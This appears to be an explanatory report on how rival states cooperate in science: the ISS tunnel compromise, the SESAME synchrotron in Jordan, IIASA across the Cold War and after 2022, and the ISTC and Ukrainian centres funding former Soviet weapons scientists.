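If Zak is right, Russia keeps the most valuable use of the port. Progress engines can push the station from there, reducing wear on Zvezda's own engines, which can't be replaced in orbit. NASA gets what it wanted most, because people no longer regularly open the tunnel. Neither side has to accept the other's explanation of the cracks.

This compromise caused fairly little disruption because the tunnel is at the end of the station and Russia has other ports. If the cracks had been in Zvezda's main cabin, where cosmonauts live and work, the Russians could not have kept using it with the hatch shut, and the agencies would have had a much stronger need to agree on whether it was safe.

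## SESAME: a laboratory shared by Middle Eastern adversaries

SESAME is an X-ray laboratory in Jordan whose synchrotron supplies intense light to experimental stations called beamlines. Two of its eight members, Israel and Iran, fought each other in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026, and both still belonged to it in May 2026. The United States and Russia, by contrast, have never had to run the space station while fighting each other.

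### A second-hand machine

Physicists started the project, and governments joined later. Eliezer Rabinovici, an Israeli theorist, was working at CERN in 1993, just after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo Accords. In *From dreams to beams*, Rabinovici (2023) recalls an Italian colleague, Sergio Fubini, telling him it was time to test his idealism about Arab–Israeli research. In November 1995 the two gathered about 100 scientists in a Bedouin tent in the Sinai desert. They had no particular machine in mind until 1997, when the accelerator physicists Herman Winick and Gustav-Adolf Voss suggested giving the Middle East BESSY I, a synchrotron that Berlin was about to close.

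The German government agreed, as long as someone else paid to dismantle and ship it. *SESAME* (Rungius 2020), a case study based on interviews and visits, reports that the head of UNESCO found $400,000 and Russia and Sweden supplied another $200,000. The crates reached Jordan in 2002.

Some scientists in the region resented the gift. "Why are we getting the garbage?" one of them remembered thinking. The planners also doubted that a rebuilt old machine would attract good researchers, so they designed a new ring with about three times the energy of BESSY I. The German parts now only speed up the electrons before they enter the new ring. But Rungius thinks it would have been much harder, perhaps impossible, to win support for the project without a machine to start from.

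### UNESCO and the choice of Jordan

Several of the members did not recognise one another, so signing a treaty together was awkward. Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN who led the planning, borrowed a solution from CERN's founding. Each government sent its acceptance of the statutes to UNESCO, so none had to exchange documents with an enemy. SESAME is independent of UNESCO, but a UNESCO representative has a vote on its Council.

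Seven prospective members offered twelve sites between them. Iran's entry requirements counted against it, while Jordan had diplomatic relations with every member. Schopper could not get a meeting with the right Jordanian officials, so he called a former student who had become vice-president of a Jordanian university. The former student invited him to dinner with a prince, and the next day Schopper met King Abdullah II. According to Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* (2017), the king promised a site, money for the building, and access for scientists from anywhere in the world. Schopper believed no other country could have met those conditions. The interim council chose Jordan in April 2000.

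Jordan has gained a good deal of influence in return. Khaled Toukan, a former Jordanian minister who also chaired the country's atomic energy commission, has directed the laboratory without pay since 2005. Israel had asked for a Palestinian director but did not get one.

### Votes and dues

SESAME's statutes let each member send up to two delegates to the Council, who share one vote (English text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *中東における実験科学及び応用のための放射光国際センター(SESAME)規定*). Observers such as the United States, Russia, China and the European Union may attend but cannot vote. The budget, the programme, the appointment of the director and the admission of most new members need a two-thirds majority. If all eight members and UNESCO vote, these decisions need six of the nine votes, so neither Israel nor Iran can block one alone.

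Expelling a member is much harder. The member must have failed to meet its obligations, and all the others must agree, so a single friendly government can protect it. But three-quarters of the members, or six of the eight, can revise the statutes. In principle, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey could therefore rewrite the expulsion rule against the wishes of the other two members, Israel and Cyprus.

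SESAME's other members have a strong reason to keep Israel in. Rungius concluded that the European Union would not have supported the laboratory without it. The members have also shown restraint when they disagreed about the statutes. After the United Nations upgraded the Palestinians' status in 2012, the Palestinians demanded that SESAME's charter call them the "state of Palestine", and Israel threatened to walk out. According to Toukan, the Arab members persuaded the Palestinians to wait (Laub, 2017, *Despite conflicts, Mideast research center to launch in fall*). Israel's science ministry would not comment on a closed meeting.

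The members pay annual dues according to their means. In 2012, four of them also promised extra money to build the machine.

| Member | Annual dues, 2018 | Extra pledge, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | $913,000 | $5 million, unpaid |
| Israel | $913,000 | $5 million, paid |
| Turkey | $913,000 | $5 million, paid |
| Pakistan | $913,000 | None |
| Jordan | About $520,000 | $5 million, paid |
| Egypt | About $520,000 | None |
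| Cyprus | About $520,000 | None |
| Palestinian Authority | About $60,000 | None |

Dues for 2018 totaled about $5.3 million, but several members were behind on payments. A member loses its vote once it owes more than the current year's dues, and it is treated as having left if it pays nothing for four years in a row. The Council can excuse a member if circumstances beyond its control prevent it from paying.

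In practice the Council has been very patient with members that do not pay. Bahrain stopped paying in 2005 and remained a member until 2017. Excluding a debtor would end any hope of collecting the money, and SESAME needed it. In 2018 the laboratory had to stop running a beamline for weeks because of the cost of electricity, which took up 30 to 40 percent of the budget. A solar power plant, which the European Union funded through the Jordanian government, has supplied the laboratory since 2019.

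### The pledges of 2012

SESAME's building opened in 2008 with almost nothing in it. The members had agreed to share the running costs, but most could not afford a new machine, and outside donors kept refusing to pay for one. Rabinovici feared the project would fail and asked the Israeli finance ministry for $5 million. The ministry agreed on condition that other members contributed too. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged $5 million.

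The promises persuaded outsiders that the members were serious. The European Union gave CERN €5 million to work with SESAME's staff on making the new ring's magnets, and Italy paid for equipment that accelerates the electrons. The United States helped with training but gave much less money. American officials were wary of a law against funding organisations that recognise Palestine. UNESCO recognises Palestine, but the president of SESAME's Council argued that the law did not apply to SESAME because it was an independent laboratory.

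Iran has never paid the $5 million it pledged. CERN Courier's *SESAME* (2015) reported that sanctions prevented Iran from paying either the pledge or its annual dues. Rabinovici wrote more cautiously that Iran "claims" to recognise the commitment but to be obstructed by sanctions. The United States and Europe lifted many sanctions in January 2016, and the United States did not reimpose its own until 2018, so Iran may have been able to pay in between. But foreign banks were still wary of Iranian transfers in those years, and it is hard to tell how much of the delay was Iran's choice.

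The machine started without Iran's money. Israel, Jordan and Turkey supplied $15 million of the promised $20 million, and donors gave much of the beamline equipment. The project would have suffered far more if a member had failed to deliver a component that no one else could supply.

### Killings and wars

In January 2010 the Iranian physicist Massoud Ali Mohammadi attended a Council meeting in Jordan. Several days later a bomb on a motorcycle killed him outside his home in Tehran. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. Later that year an attack in Tehran killed a second Iranian connected with SESAME, the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari, and Iran again accused Israel, according to *SESAME science centre inaugurated Jordan* (2017).

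Relations between Israel and Turkey also collapsed that year. In May, Israeli commandos boarded a Turkish ship that was trying to break the blockade of Gaza, and nine Turkish activists died. Toukan called it "a very tense moment". The Council still held its next meeting, about six months after Ali Mohammadi's death. An Iranian later served as one of its two vice-presidents, and Rabinovici became a vice-president in 2014.

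Attending SESAME meetings has been harder than the attendance record suggests. According to an article on the Israeli website Madan, no country's scientists had ever missed a meeting of the members, except when Morocco barred the Israelis. But when Iran wanted to host a meeting, the Israelis helped by saying they would not apply to go. The members have avoided many such problems by holding most meetings in Jordan or Europe.

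The laboratory kept working during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. A new beamline received its first users in February 2024, and in Horizons' *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024), a scientist who had visited twice in 2023 talks about returning in 2024. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025. *Researchers express 'grave concern' over attacks on Iranian institutions and science* (Banks, 2026) notes that the fighting damaged two Israeli research institutions, the Weizmann Institute and Ben Gurion University. By December SESAME was inviting proposals for new experiments.

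The war that began on 28 February 2026 was much harder on researchers. American and Israeli strikes hit more than 30 Iranian universities, according to local authorities quoted in *Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research* (2026). Many Iranian institutions closed and moved teaching online, though internet access was limited. According to AFP's *Air France extends Mideast flight suspensions to May 3* (2026), major airlines largely stopped flying to the Middle East, and Air France was still extending its suspension when the United States and Iran announced a ceasefire on 7 April.

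SESAME's Council met six weeks later, on 19 and 20 May, at the European synchrotron in Grenoble. The synchrotron's operator, ESRF (2026), listed both Iran and Israel as SESAME members. It named the Council's president, Rolf Heuer, and Toukan among those present, but no national delegates. Iranians and Israelis may have sat in the same room, or one or both countries may have stayed away. The Council has also met in Europe in calmer times, so the location is weak evidence either way. At the meeting, an Italian laboratory, Elettra Sincrotrone Trieste, signed over a magnetic device for producing X-rays, so at least one donor still expected SESAME to have a future.

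Iran fired missiles at Israel on 7 June for the first time since the ceasefire, according to Jordan Times' *Israel reports incoming Iranian missiles in first since Mideast war ceasefire* (2026). In July Iran, a member of SESAME, struck Jordan, the laboratory's host. On 22 July the European Union's aviation agency asked airlines to avoid Jordanian airspace, according to L'Orient Today's *EU aviation agency adds Jordan to no-fly warning list as fighting continues* (2026).

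It is unclear how many experiments SESAME ran in these months. Before the war, it had planned a round of experiments from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Ankara University's *SESAME Call for Proposals Announcement* (2025). When SESAME invited proposals, with a deadline of 22 September 2026, it still planned to hold the round, but from January to June 2027. It may have needed the extra three months for experiments it had postponed, though a technical problem could also have caused the delay.

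### Who uses the laboratory

By 2025 SESAME had received 1,038 proposals from 45 countries (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025, *SESAME*). International experts judge the proposals on scientific merit, and usually 50 to 60 percent get time on the machine. Paying dues does not entitle a country to machine time. Turkey is a partial exception because it has paid for a new beamline that will be reserved for Turkish scientists part of the time.

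Figures for Iranian and Israeli users are scarce. In an early round for the infrared beamline, Iranians submitted three of the 19 proposals and won beam time for one, while Israelis submitted none, according to a 2019 presentation from the German laboratory DESY. Israelis later did high-quality research at SESAME, according to Rabinovici, writing in 2023. Neither account gives the number of Iranians or Israelis who travelled to Jordan.

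Israeli scientists need the laboratory less than most other members' scientists do, because they already have access to better machines in Europe and can find it easier to fly there than to cross the border into Jordan. *Rocky science and diplomacy in the Middle East* (Abbany, 2019) reported that Palestinians had yet to benefit from SESAME, partly because their universities often lacked the resources to prepare a successful proposal. Judging proposals on merit keeps politics out of the selection, but it favours countries that already have strong laboratories.

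### Better relations, or survival despite bad ones

SESAME's founders hoped that working together would help people from hostile countries understand one another. Some staff say it has. An Iranian, an Egyptian and a Palestinian were working on the beamlines when Laub visited in 2017, and the Iranian said the secret was to avoid politics. Researchers from different countries have also run joint projects, such as a breast cancer study by an Iranian scientist and two Jordanian doctoral students.

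A synchrotron's users do not have to cooperate, however. A team typically comes for a few days, measures its own samples and goes home. An Israeli and an Iranian could both use SESAME for years without meeting. One scientist told Rungius that an Israeli had the right to work there, but that he himself would not collaborate with one. He also described a group leaving the room when an Israeli began a talk at a users' meeting. Rungius interviewed only a few people in depth, so their opinions may not be typical. But Lausi and colleagues, who include SESAME's Council president, concede that the aim of bringing the region's people together "remains elusive".

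Nobody has compared the attitudes of SESAME's users with those of similar scientists who never went. Even if a comparison found a difference, it would be hard to interpret, because people who hate the other side are unlikely to apply. SESAME's failure to prevent war between Israel and Iran is weak evidence against the founders, since a laboratory with about 45 permanent staff had no realistic chance of preventing it. There is better evidence that rivals can keep a laboratory running when relations between them are very bad.

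Iran and Israel have probably both remained members largely because the stakes are low. The largest annual dues are less than a million dollars, and the statutes forbid secret research and require the laboratory to publish its results, so neither country has to worry that the other will gain a military advantage from the machine. Staying is also easy, because a government can remain a member without sending scientists, and Iran has remained one without paying its pledge. Continued membership is therefore a much weaker sign of cooperation than a Russian and an American working together on the space station.

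European governments and laboratories also supplied money, equipment and training that the members would have struggled to replace, and all three presidents of the Council have been former heads of CERN. Any member that forced out a rival would have risked losing this support for everyone. But Saudi Arabia stayed out because Iran was included.

Because little is at stake in SESAME, its members can easily tolerate it but also easily neglect it. Rabinovici complained in 2023 that many of the parties seemed indifferent to its budget. Bahrain gradually dropped out without a dispute, and by 2025 Pakistan, which is not at war with any other member, had indicated it was inclined to leave.

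## IIASA: an East–West research institute in the Cold War

Like SESAME, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) had to bring together countries that did not all recognise one another. The United States did not recognise East Germany, so the founders made scientific bodies, not governments, the members. They still expected governments to fund the institute, but the American government stopped doing so in the early 1980s.

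### Six years of negotiation

The idea for IIASA came from the White House. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson wanted to build bridges to the Soviet bloc, so he asked McGeorge Bundy, a former adviser who ran the Ford Foundation, to explore an East–West institute. It would study problems that all advanced economies shared, such as pollution, traffic and health care. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, notes that in the report on his first trip to Moscow and Western Europe, Bundy argued for the institute purely on the value of the research and never mentioned bridge-building.

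The Soviet negotiator was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of Premier Alexei Kosygin. He hoped to learn American methods of planning and management, and he wanted East Germany to join the institute. If the members were academies rather than governments, Washington would not have to sign an agreement with the East German government. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor on the American team, recalled in 1992 that it was not very clear what "nongovernmental" meant, since governments would finance the institute.

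The formula also gave the negotiators more freedom. They acted in a personal capacity, although each had a clear channel to his government. Gvishiani could keep the Soviet foreign ministry largely out of the talks.

The talks survived several crises. In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans cancelled their trip to the first planning meeting, in England, because of tension over Berlin. Gvishiani was signalling renewed interest within weeks, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August had no visible effect on the talks. In Moscow the next summer, Gvishiani and Bundy took a walk in the woods with a few others and agreed that the institute would work in English and be based in Britain, with an American director and a Soviet chairman of its council.

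According to Raiffa, the British site fell through after Britain expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. France then offered a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau, full of historic rooms where the institute could not put up blackboards or install computers. Austria offered a dilapidated palace at Laxenburg, which would cost the institute much less.

Tax also counted against France. France could exempt the institute from tax only through a treaty between governments, and the United States and West Germany would not sign one while an East German body was a member. Austria could grant the exemption without a treaty.

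Even choosing a name was difficult, because somebody objected to every suggestion. Raiffa proposed "applied systems analysis" because he thought nobody would know what it meant. In practice, it means using mathematical and computer models to study large problems with many interacting parts. Organizations from twelve countries signed the charter in London in October 1972, and Raiffa became the first director, with Gvishiani as chairman.

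### Dues, votes and staff

The negotiators first planned for eight members. The American and Soviet members would each pay a third of the budget, and the other six would split the remaining third equally. When four more joined, each paid the same as one of those six. The American and Soviet members therefore each paid six times as much as any of the other ten, or 27 percent of the total (6/22), and Bulgaria paid as much as Japan. East Germany and Poland would have paid less if dues had depended on national wealth, but they preferred the simpler formula.

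The voting rules gave each bloc a veto. McDonald reports that the draft charter of October 1971 let the Council decide by simple majority but also required three-quarters of the founding members, or nine of the twelve. The seven Western founders therefore needed two of the five Eastern ones, and the Eastern founders needed four from the West. Because the rule counted only founders, neither bloc could dilute the other's veto by bringing in new members. Neither superpower could block a decision alone, because that took four founders.

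The Council hardly ever used these rules. Raiffa remembered only one real vote, on where to put the institute. On everything else, the members talked until they found wording they could all accept.

Some of the hardest bargaining concerned staff and research.

| Issue | What the Soviets and their allies wanted | What the West wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | National quotas, and a strong say for national bodies | The director decides | The director chose Soviet staff from lists that the Soviet member supplied |
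| Length of contracts | At least two years | Short fixed terms | A shorter minimum |
| Research | Methods | Practical problems | Both |
| Publications | Approval by national bodies, which Japan also wanted | No approval | A disclaimer that the views were the authors' own |

The Soviet lists could have let Moscow decide who worked at IIASA, but if Raiffa found nobody suitable on a list, the Soviet member could add names. By the end of Raiffa's three-year term, he and his staff were no longer confined to lists, and he had begun asking for people by name. Moscow had also learned that unqualified people did not last and brought little useful knowledge home.

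Mutual suspicion slowed work in the first months. Every cheque needed the signatures of both Raiffa and his Soviet deputy, Alexander Letov, who was often in Moscow while Raiffa was in Massachusetts. A payment of $50 could take three weeks. The Ford Foundation gave Raiffa a separate fund of $300,000, which he spent without prior approval. The Council then reviewed what he had bought and refilled the fund.

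The members agreed early on to avoid military subjects, and at first they avoided many other subjects too. Gvishiani did not want a project on population, which he said Moscow regarded as a capitalist problem. Three years later a Soviet review complained that the institute had nothing on population, so he and Raiffa included it in a new project on food. In 1974 the Council refused to let IIASA host a summer of informal work on the economics of deep-sea mining, because governments were negotiating over the law of the sea. Energy was less contentious. IIASA began an energy programme in 1973, after the first oil shock, and it was the institute's largest for the rest of the decade.

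### Spying allegations and the American withdrawal

IIASA's founders tried to make it unattractive to spies. The director controlled hiring, which made it harder for a government to place an agent there, and the institute did no confidential research. Raiffa also kept no secret files and never locked his office. He tolerated staff who probably worked for intelligence services, which dismayed American officials. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly there to watch their own countrymen.

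These precautions did not protect the institute from accusations. In 1981 a British magazine alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned immediately because the allegation alone could damage the institute.

By then Ronald Reagan was president, and his administration preferred pressuring the Soviet Union to cooperating with it. It proposed halving the international budget of the National Science Foundation, which paid the American dues, and the foundation chose to drop IIASA. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration then cut it from the next year's budget, adding national security to its earlier complaints about poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress rejected the earlier complaints but left the question of security to the president.

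The American member was the National Academy of Sciences. Its president wrote to the White House that the academy had reviewed the classified documents and believed it should stay in IIASA. The White House science adviser replied that the government was withdrawing all support. He cited Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland, which had nothing to do with IIASA. The academy gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1982.

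If the United States government had been the member, that would probably have ended American participation. But another scientific body could take the academy's place, and Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which took over the membership on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million from private foundations and companies for that year, 57 percent of what it owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before.

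The Soviet Union nearly left as well, since many in Moscow saw no reason to pay if Washington did not. Senior officials had decided to withdraw, but Gvishiani won over his superior, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. The Soviet member was formally a scientific academy, but the state clearly decided whether it stayed. Moscow had no private foundations that could have rescued the membership if Andropov had refused.

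Britain left IIASA when the Royal Society withdrew, citing the American decision and the quality of IIASA's research, though it later took back the second reason. A British engineering society offered to take the Royal Society's place but could not find the money.

The institute survived partly because the other members were patient with the Americans. In 1984 the State Department allowed government support for individual projects, subject to a security review. The American Academy submitted six projects in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected them 17 months later. By 1987 the American member was paying about half of its dues, and most East European members had cut their hard-currency payments to match. The institute's Council lowered the official dues accordingly. President George H. W. Bush decided to restore support at the end of 1989, as the Cold War was ending and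 the White House wanted more research on climate change.

Non-governmental membership therefore kept the United States represented at IIASA for seven years against the wishes of the White House. It did not secure the money, and it worked only because the United States had rich private donors. McDonald thinks the number of members also mattered, because an institute with only an American and a Soviet member would have been much less likely to survive. It is still unclear whether the security fears were justified. When McDonald wrote, some people thought the classified record fully supported the withdrawal, and others called it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

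### A model of acid rain

While the US government was refusing to pay its dues, IIASA produced RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a computer model of acid rain in Europe that governments used in negotiations. Coal-fired power stations release sulphur, which the wind can carry onto other countries' lakes and forests. A government may therefore gain more from cleaner power stations abroad than from its own. A model such as RAINS estimates how much each country emits, where the pollution lands, what harm it does and what it would cost to emit less.

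Suppose 30 percent of one country's sulphur and 60 percent of another's falls on the same forest. Removing a tonne at the source costs $500 in the first country and $200 in the second. To keep one tonne off the forest, the first country must remove 3.3 tonnes, at a cost of about $1,670. The second needs to remove only 1.7 tonnes, for about $330. If both countries accept these figures, they can see that cleaning up the second country's power stations costs a fifth as much, and bargain over who should pay.

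According to McDonald, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which had members in both blocs, has used RAINS since 1986 as the main scientific support for negotiations under a 1979 treaty on cross-border air pollution. This was a big change for an institute whose Council had been afraid to take up the law of the sea twelve years earlier.

Governments probably trusted the model more because IIASA employed people from both blocs and did no secret work, and because a 1990 book set out the model's science for anyone to examine. They could also check some of the figures themselves. A ministry knew how much coal its power stations burned and could object if the model had the wrong number. It could not check its neighbours' coal figures so easily, but measuring the sulphur in its own rain would give it some idea if those figures were far too low.

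The governments also risked fairly little by using RAINS. They used it to help decide what to promise, and a government that disliked the result could refuse to sign. They would presumably have been more suspicious of a model used to check whether they had kept their promises.

IIASA's effect on East–West relations is harder to assess. McDonald, who worked there, concluded that it succeeded as a bridge, because scientists from both blocs worked together for years, largely without interference. But he found little evidence that what they learned about each other systematically influenced any government's policy. Solly Zuckerman, the British scientist who chaired the planning, wrote in 1988 that there was "little to boast about" on East–West understanding.

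Economic reform is a partial exception. In 1989 an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev encouraged IIASA to bring Eastern and Western economists together to discuss how to reform the Soviet economy. Gorbachev made little use of their work, but Boris Yeltsin made more, and in November 1991 he appointed Petr Aven, a project participant, as a minister.

### Russian and American membership since 2022

Russia and Ukraine have both stayed in IIASA since the invasion. IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the two countries' academies among the institute's 19 members at the end of 2025, along with bodies from China, Iran and Israel. The National Academy of Sciences is once again the American member.

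The other members could have tried to remove Russia, because the Council can vote to end a country's membership, according to IIASA's *Governance*. The Council ended France's membership in 1993. Russia's continued membership therefore resembles the survival of CERN's agreement with Dubna more than Russia's place in ITER, which a treaty protects. In April 2022 Albert van Jaarsveld, then IIASA's director general, argued publicly against cutting all ties with Russian science. IIASA reported that he and three co-authors wanted cooperation to stop wherever it had military implications, but thought that an institution that gave up its neutrality would never get it back.

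The figures below, from IIASA's *Russian Federation* and IIASA's *United States of America*, cover 2021 to 2025.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Staff from the country | 31 | 57 |
| Publications by IIASA researchers from the country | 168 | 184 |
| Visits by IIASA staff to the country | 42 | 265 |
| Visits to IIASA from the country | 13 | 94 |
| Projects with a funder from the country | 5 | 60 |

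Russians at IIASA publish nearly as much as Americans do, but the institute has far less contact with Russia itself. The figures include the year before the invasion, so they don't show how much of this gap the war caused. Some research on Russia has continued. In 2025 IIASA reported a study that used data from the Russian internet company Yandex to measure how closely people in Moscow and St Petersburg kept to social distancing during the pandemic.

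Suspicion of Russian influence has returned too. In May 2025 the newspaper Der Standard alleged that an IIASA researcher had links to a Russian foundation under European Union sanctions. The researcher denied it, and an internal review found no evidence for it, according to IIASA's *Official statement on recent media coverage in Der Standard* (2025). Austria's science ministry, BMFWF (2025), told parliament that the Vienna police had dropped sanctions proceedings in July. This time the American member did not leave over the allegation.

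Funding is still a weak point. Members' contributions fell by 22 percent in 2025, to 8.9 million euros, and staff accepted temporary sacrifices to save money. Outside contracts and grants, which now bring in about 71 percent of the institute's income, more than made up for the fall. The United States has provided a five-year grant, and China has decided to double its contribution from 2026. IIASA still ranks disruption from outside political and financial decisions as its greatest risk.

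## Science centres for former Soviet weapons scientists

The United States and its allies paid for nearly everything at the two science centres set up after the Soviet collapse, and institutes in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours received the money. At IIASA, by contrast, the American and Soviet members owed equal dues.

The Soviet Union had run several hundred institutes that developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review of both centres by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites estimates that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked at these institutes in 1991. Many then lost their jobs or much of their pay, which could have made an offer from Iran, Iraq or North Korea tempting. US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced the Moscow centre, the International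 Science and Technology Center (ISTC), in February 1992, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010).

The founders began applying the ISTC's agreement provisionally in March 1994, while they waited for the Russian parliament to ratify it, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. By then, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States had signed an agreement for the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, based in Kyiv. NTI describes the two agreements as identical in substance.

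### Who paid and who decided

The four founding parties of the International Science and Technology Center (the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities) each had one vote on its governing board. Most decisions, including the operating budget, required consensus, so Russia could veto them. But under the founding agreement, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* (1996), a project needed only the written consent of the state where the scientists would work and agreement among the parties from outside the former Soviet Union. Russia could therefore block projects on its own territory but not in Kazakhstan, and it had no vote on which projects the others funded.

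By 2000 the ISTC's board had a fifth seat, which Armenia held on behalf of itself and four other recipient countries. The Ukrainian centre's board consisted of the United States, Canada, Ukraine and the European Union, which had replaced Sweden.

The table shows how much each source had provided for projects from 1994 to March 2001, in millions of dollars, according to GAO.

| Source | Moscow centre | Ukrainian centre |
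|---|---|---|
| United States | 126.6 | 32.7 |
| European Union | 98.3 | 6.3 |
| Japan | 36.4 | 0.7 |
| Canada | 0 | 1.9 |
| Other countries | 16.2 | 0.1 |
| Private companies | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Total | 283.2 | 45.3 |

Russia provided the Moscow centre's building, along with its maintenance, utilities and security. Most senior managers at both centres came from the funding countries, while almost all the staff who handled the projects were Russian or Ukrainian.

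By 2011 the ISTC had put more than $850 million into over 2,700 projects and supported about 76,000 scientists, most of them Russian, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. The Ukrainian centre has allocated more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects since it began, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

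### From proposal to payment

Suppose that around 2000, twelve former weapons biologists and eight junior colleagues at an institute near Moscow wanted to develop a cancer drug. They would first send their proposal through the institute to the Russian government, which had to approve it and certify that the twelve had weapons expertise. The Americans had no independent way to check that certification.

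The first step also let Russia decide which scientists the funders could reach. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal by the time of GAO's audit, so the Americans had no access to the senior scientists there. Russia's plans for its biological weapons capability were still unclear at the time.

If the Russian government approved the cancer project, the centre would forward the proposal to the funders, who each ran their own review. The American review, led by the State Department, covered about 1,000 proposals a year. Officials checked whether a project conflicted with American policy, for example because the institute was working with Iranians on sensitive technology. Two or three outside specialists assessed the science. Officials from several agencies also looked for possible military uses, and they rejected a proposal for a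 rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because it could have launched several warheads.

The reviewers usually rejected teams in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons scientists, so this team, with twelve out of twenty, would have qualified. It might still have received no funding, because before the ISTC board's March 2001 meeting, the State Department found that 92 of 148 proposals met its criteria but had money for only 31.

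Once the board approved a project, the centre's staff helped the team write a detailed work plan and budget. The institute could receive up to 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads such as heating. After checking the project's quarterly financial report, the centre paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, which made it hard for an institute's director to keep the money. Russia had also agreed not to tax these payments.

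A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. If the twelve biologists each worked 100 days in a year, they would have earned about $25,000 in total. Projects also paid for junior staff, equipment and travel to conferences, and many lasted several years. The 35 projects GAO examined had received an average of about $210,000 each from the United States.

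### Visits and audits

To approve a project, a recipient government had to agree to give inspectors access. The centre could visit the site and examine the work, equipment and accounts, and each funder could do the same for the projects it paid for. Some of the institutes had been closed to foreigners in Soviet times. The agreement gave Russia no right to visit laboratories in the funding countries.

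The centre's technical specialists and accountants spent at least one day at the institute during each project. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at results. American government auditors made 84 further audits in 1999 and 2000. Technical experts joined 44 of these to judge whether the scientists had achieved enough for the time they claimed.

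GAO staff visited nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine and found that the centres were following these procedures. In the most serious violation the Ukrainian centre reported, a scientist charged for days he had spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had worked all the days they claimed. The State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

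Inspectors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, which left time to hide a problem. They also had no right to examine anything outside the project. This second limit mattered more, because most of the scientists worked only part-time on their grants. Of the roughly 6,500 senior scientists who worked on American-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters did so for 100 days or fewer, out of a full working year of 220 days. A biologist with a 50-day grant could spend the other 170 days on work that the funders could not inspect. The project agreements also allowed Russian scientists to continue nuclear weapons research for their institutes. The audits were therefore a fairly good check on how scientists spent the grants, but a poor one on whether they had given up weapons work.

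### Did the grants keep scientists from leaving?

By the end of 2000 the United States had helped pay about 9,700 senior weapons scientists, between an eighth and a third of the total. The centres' own count, which covered all funders, was about 21,000. These figures do not show how many scientists would have sold their expertise without the money.

In 2003, Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. This included 12 percent of those with Western grants and 25 percent of the rest, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists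 Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber judged the Western programmes a success overall.

If the grants caused the whole difference, they made 130 fewer scientists in every 1,000 willing to go. But the grants were not awarded at random, and the scientists who won them may already have had better careers or more friends in the West, and therefore less reason to consider Iran. Ball and Gerber found that Western grantees were also less willing to go than scientists with only Russian grants, which suggests that success at winning grants in general does not explain the whole gap. Comparing Western grantees only with rejected applicants would have been fairer still, but there were only about 70 of those, too few for a precise estimate.

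The survey also relied on scientists' own answers, and those living partly on Western money had a reason to say what the funders hoped to hear. The State Department paid for the survey through the programme under evaluation. The Russian atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the results provide little evidence about the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

Scientists could also pass on their knowledge without leaving Russia, which a survey about moving abroad would not detect. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that institutes in Russia were increasingly training foreigners. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

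The White House budget office rated the American programme "moderately effective" in 2004. Its *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* credits the programme with helping to keep weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union during the crisis of the early 1990s. It also says the State Department needed to do more to show that the scientists had stayed in peaceful work.

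Some critics thought the grants did harm by keeping weapons institutes alive. In a 2007 GAO study of similar US Energy Department programmes, laboratory officials in Russia and Ukraine said foreign grants had helped them recruit and keep important staff. The following year Congress discovered that some institutes with American funding were also working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, believed supporting the institutes had probably undone whatever good the ISTC achieved, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin quits 1bln aid for weapons program*. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, replied that Russia's weapons institutes were much less of a threat to the United States than those of Iran or North Korea.

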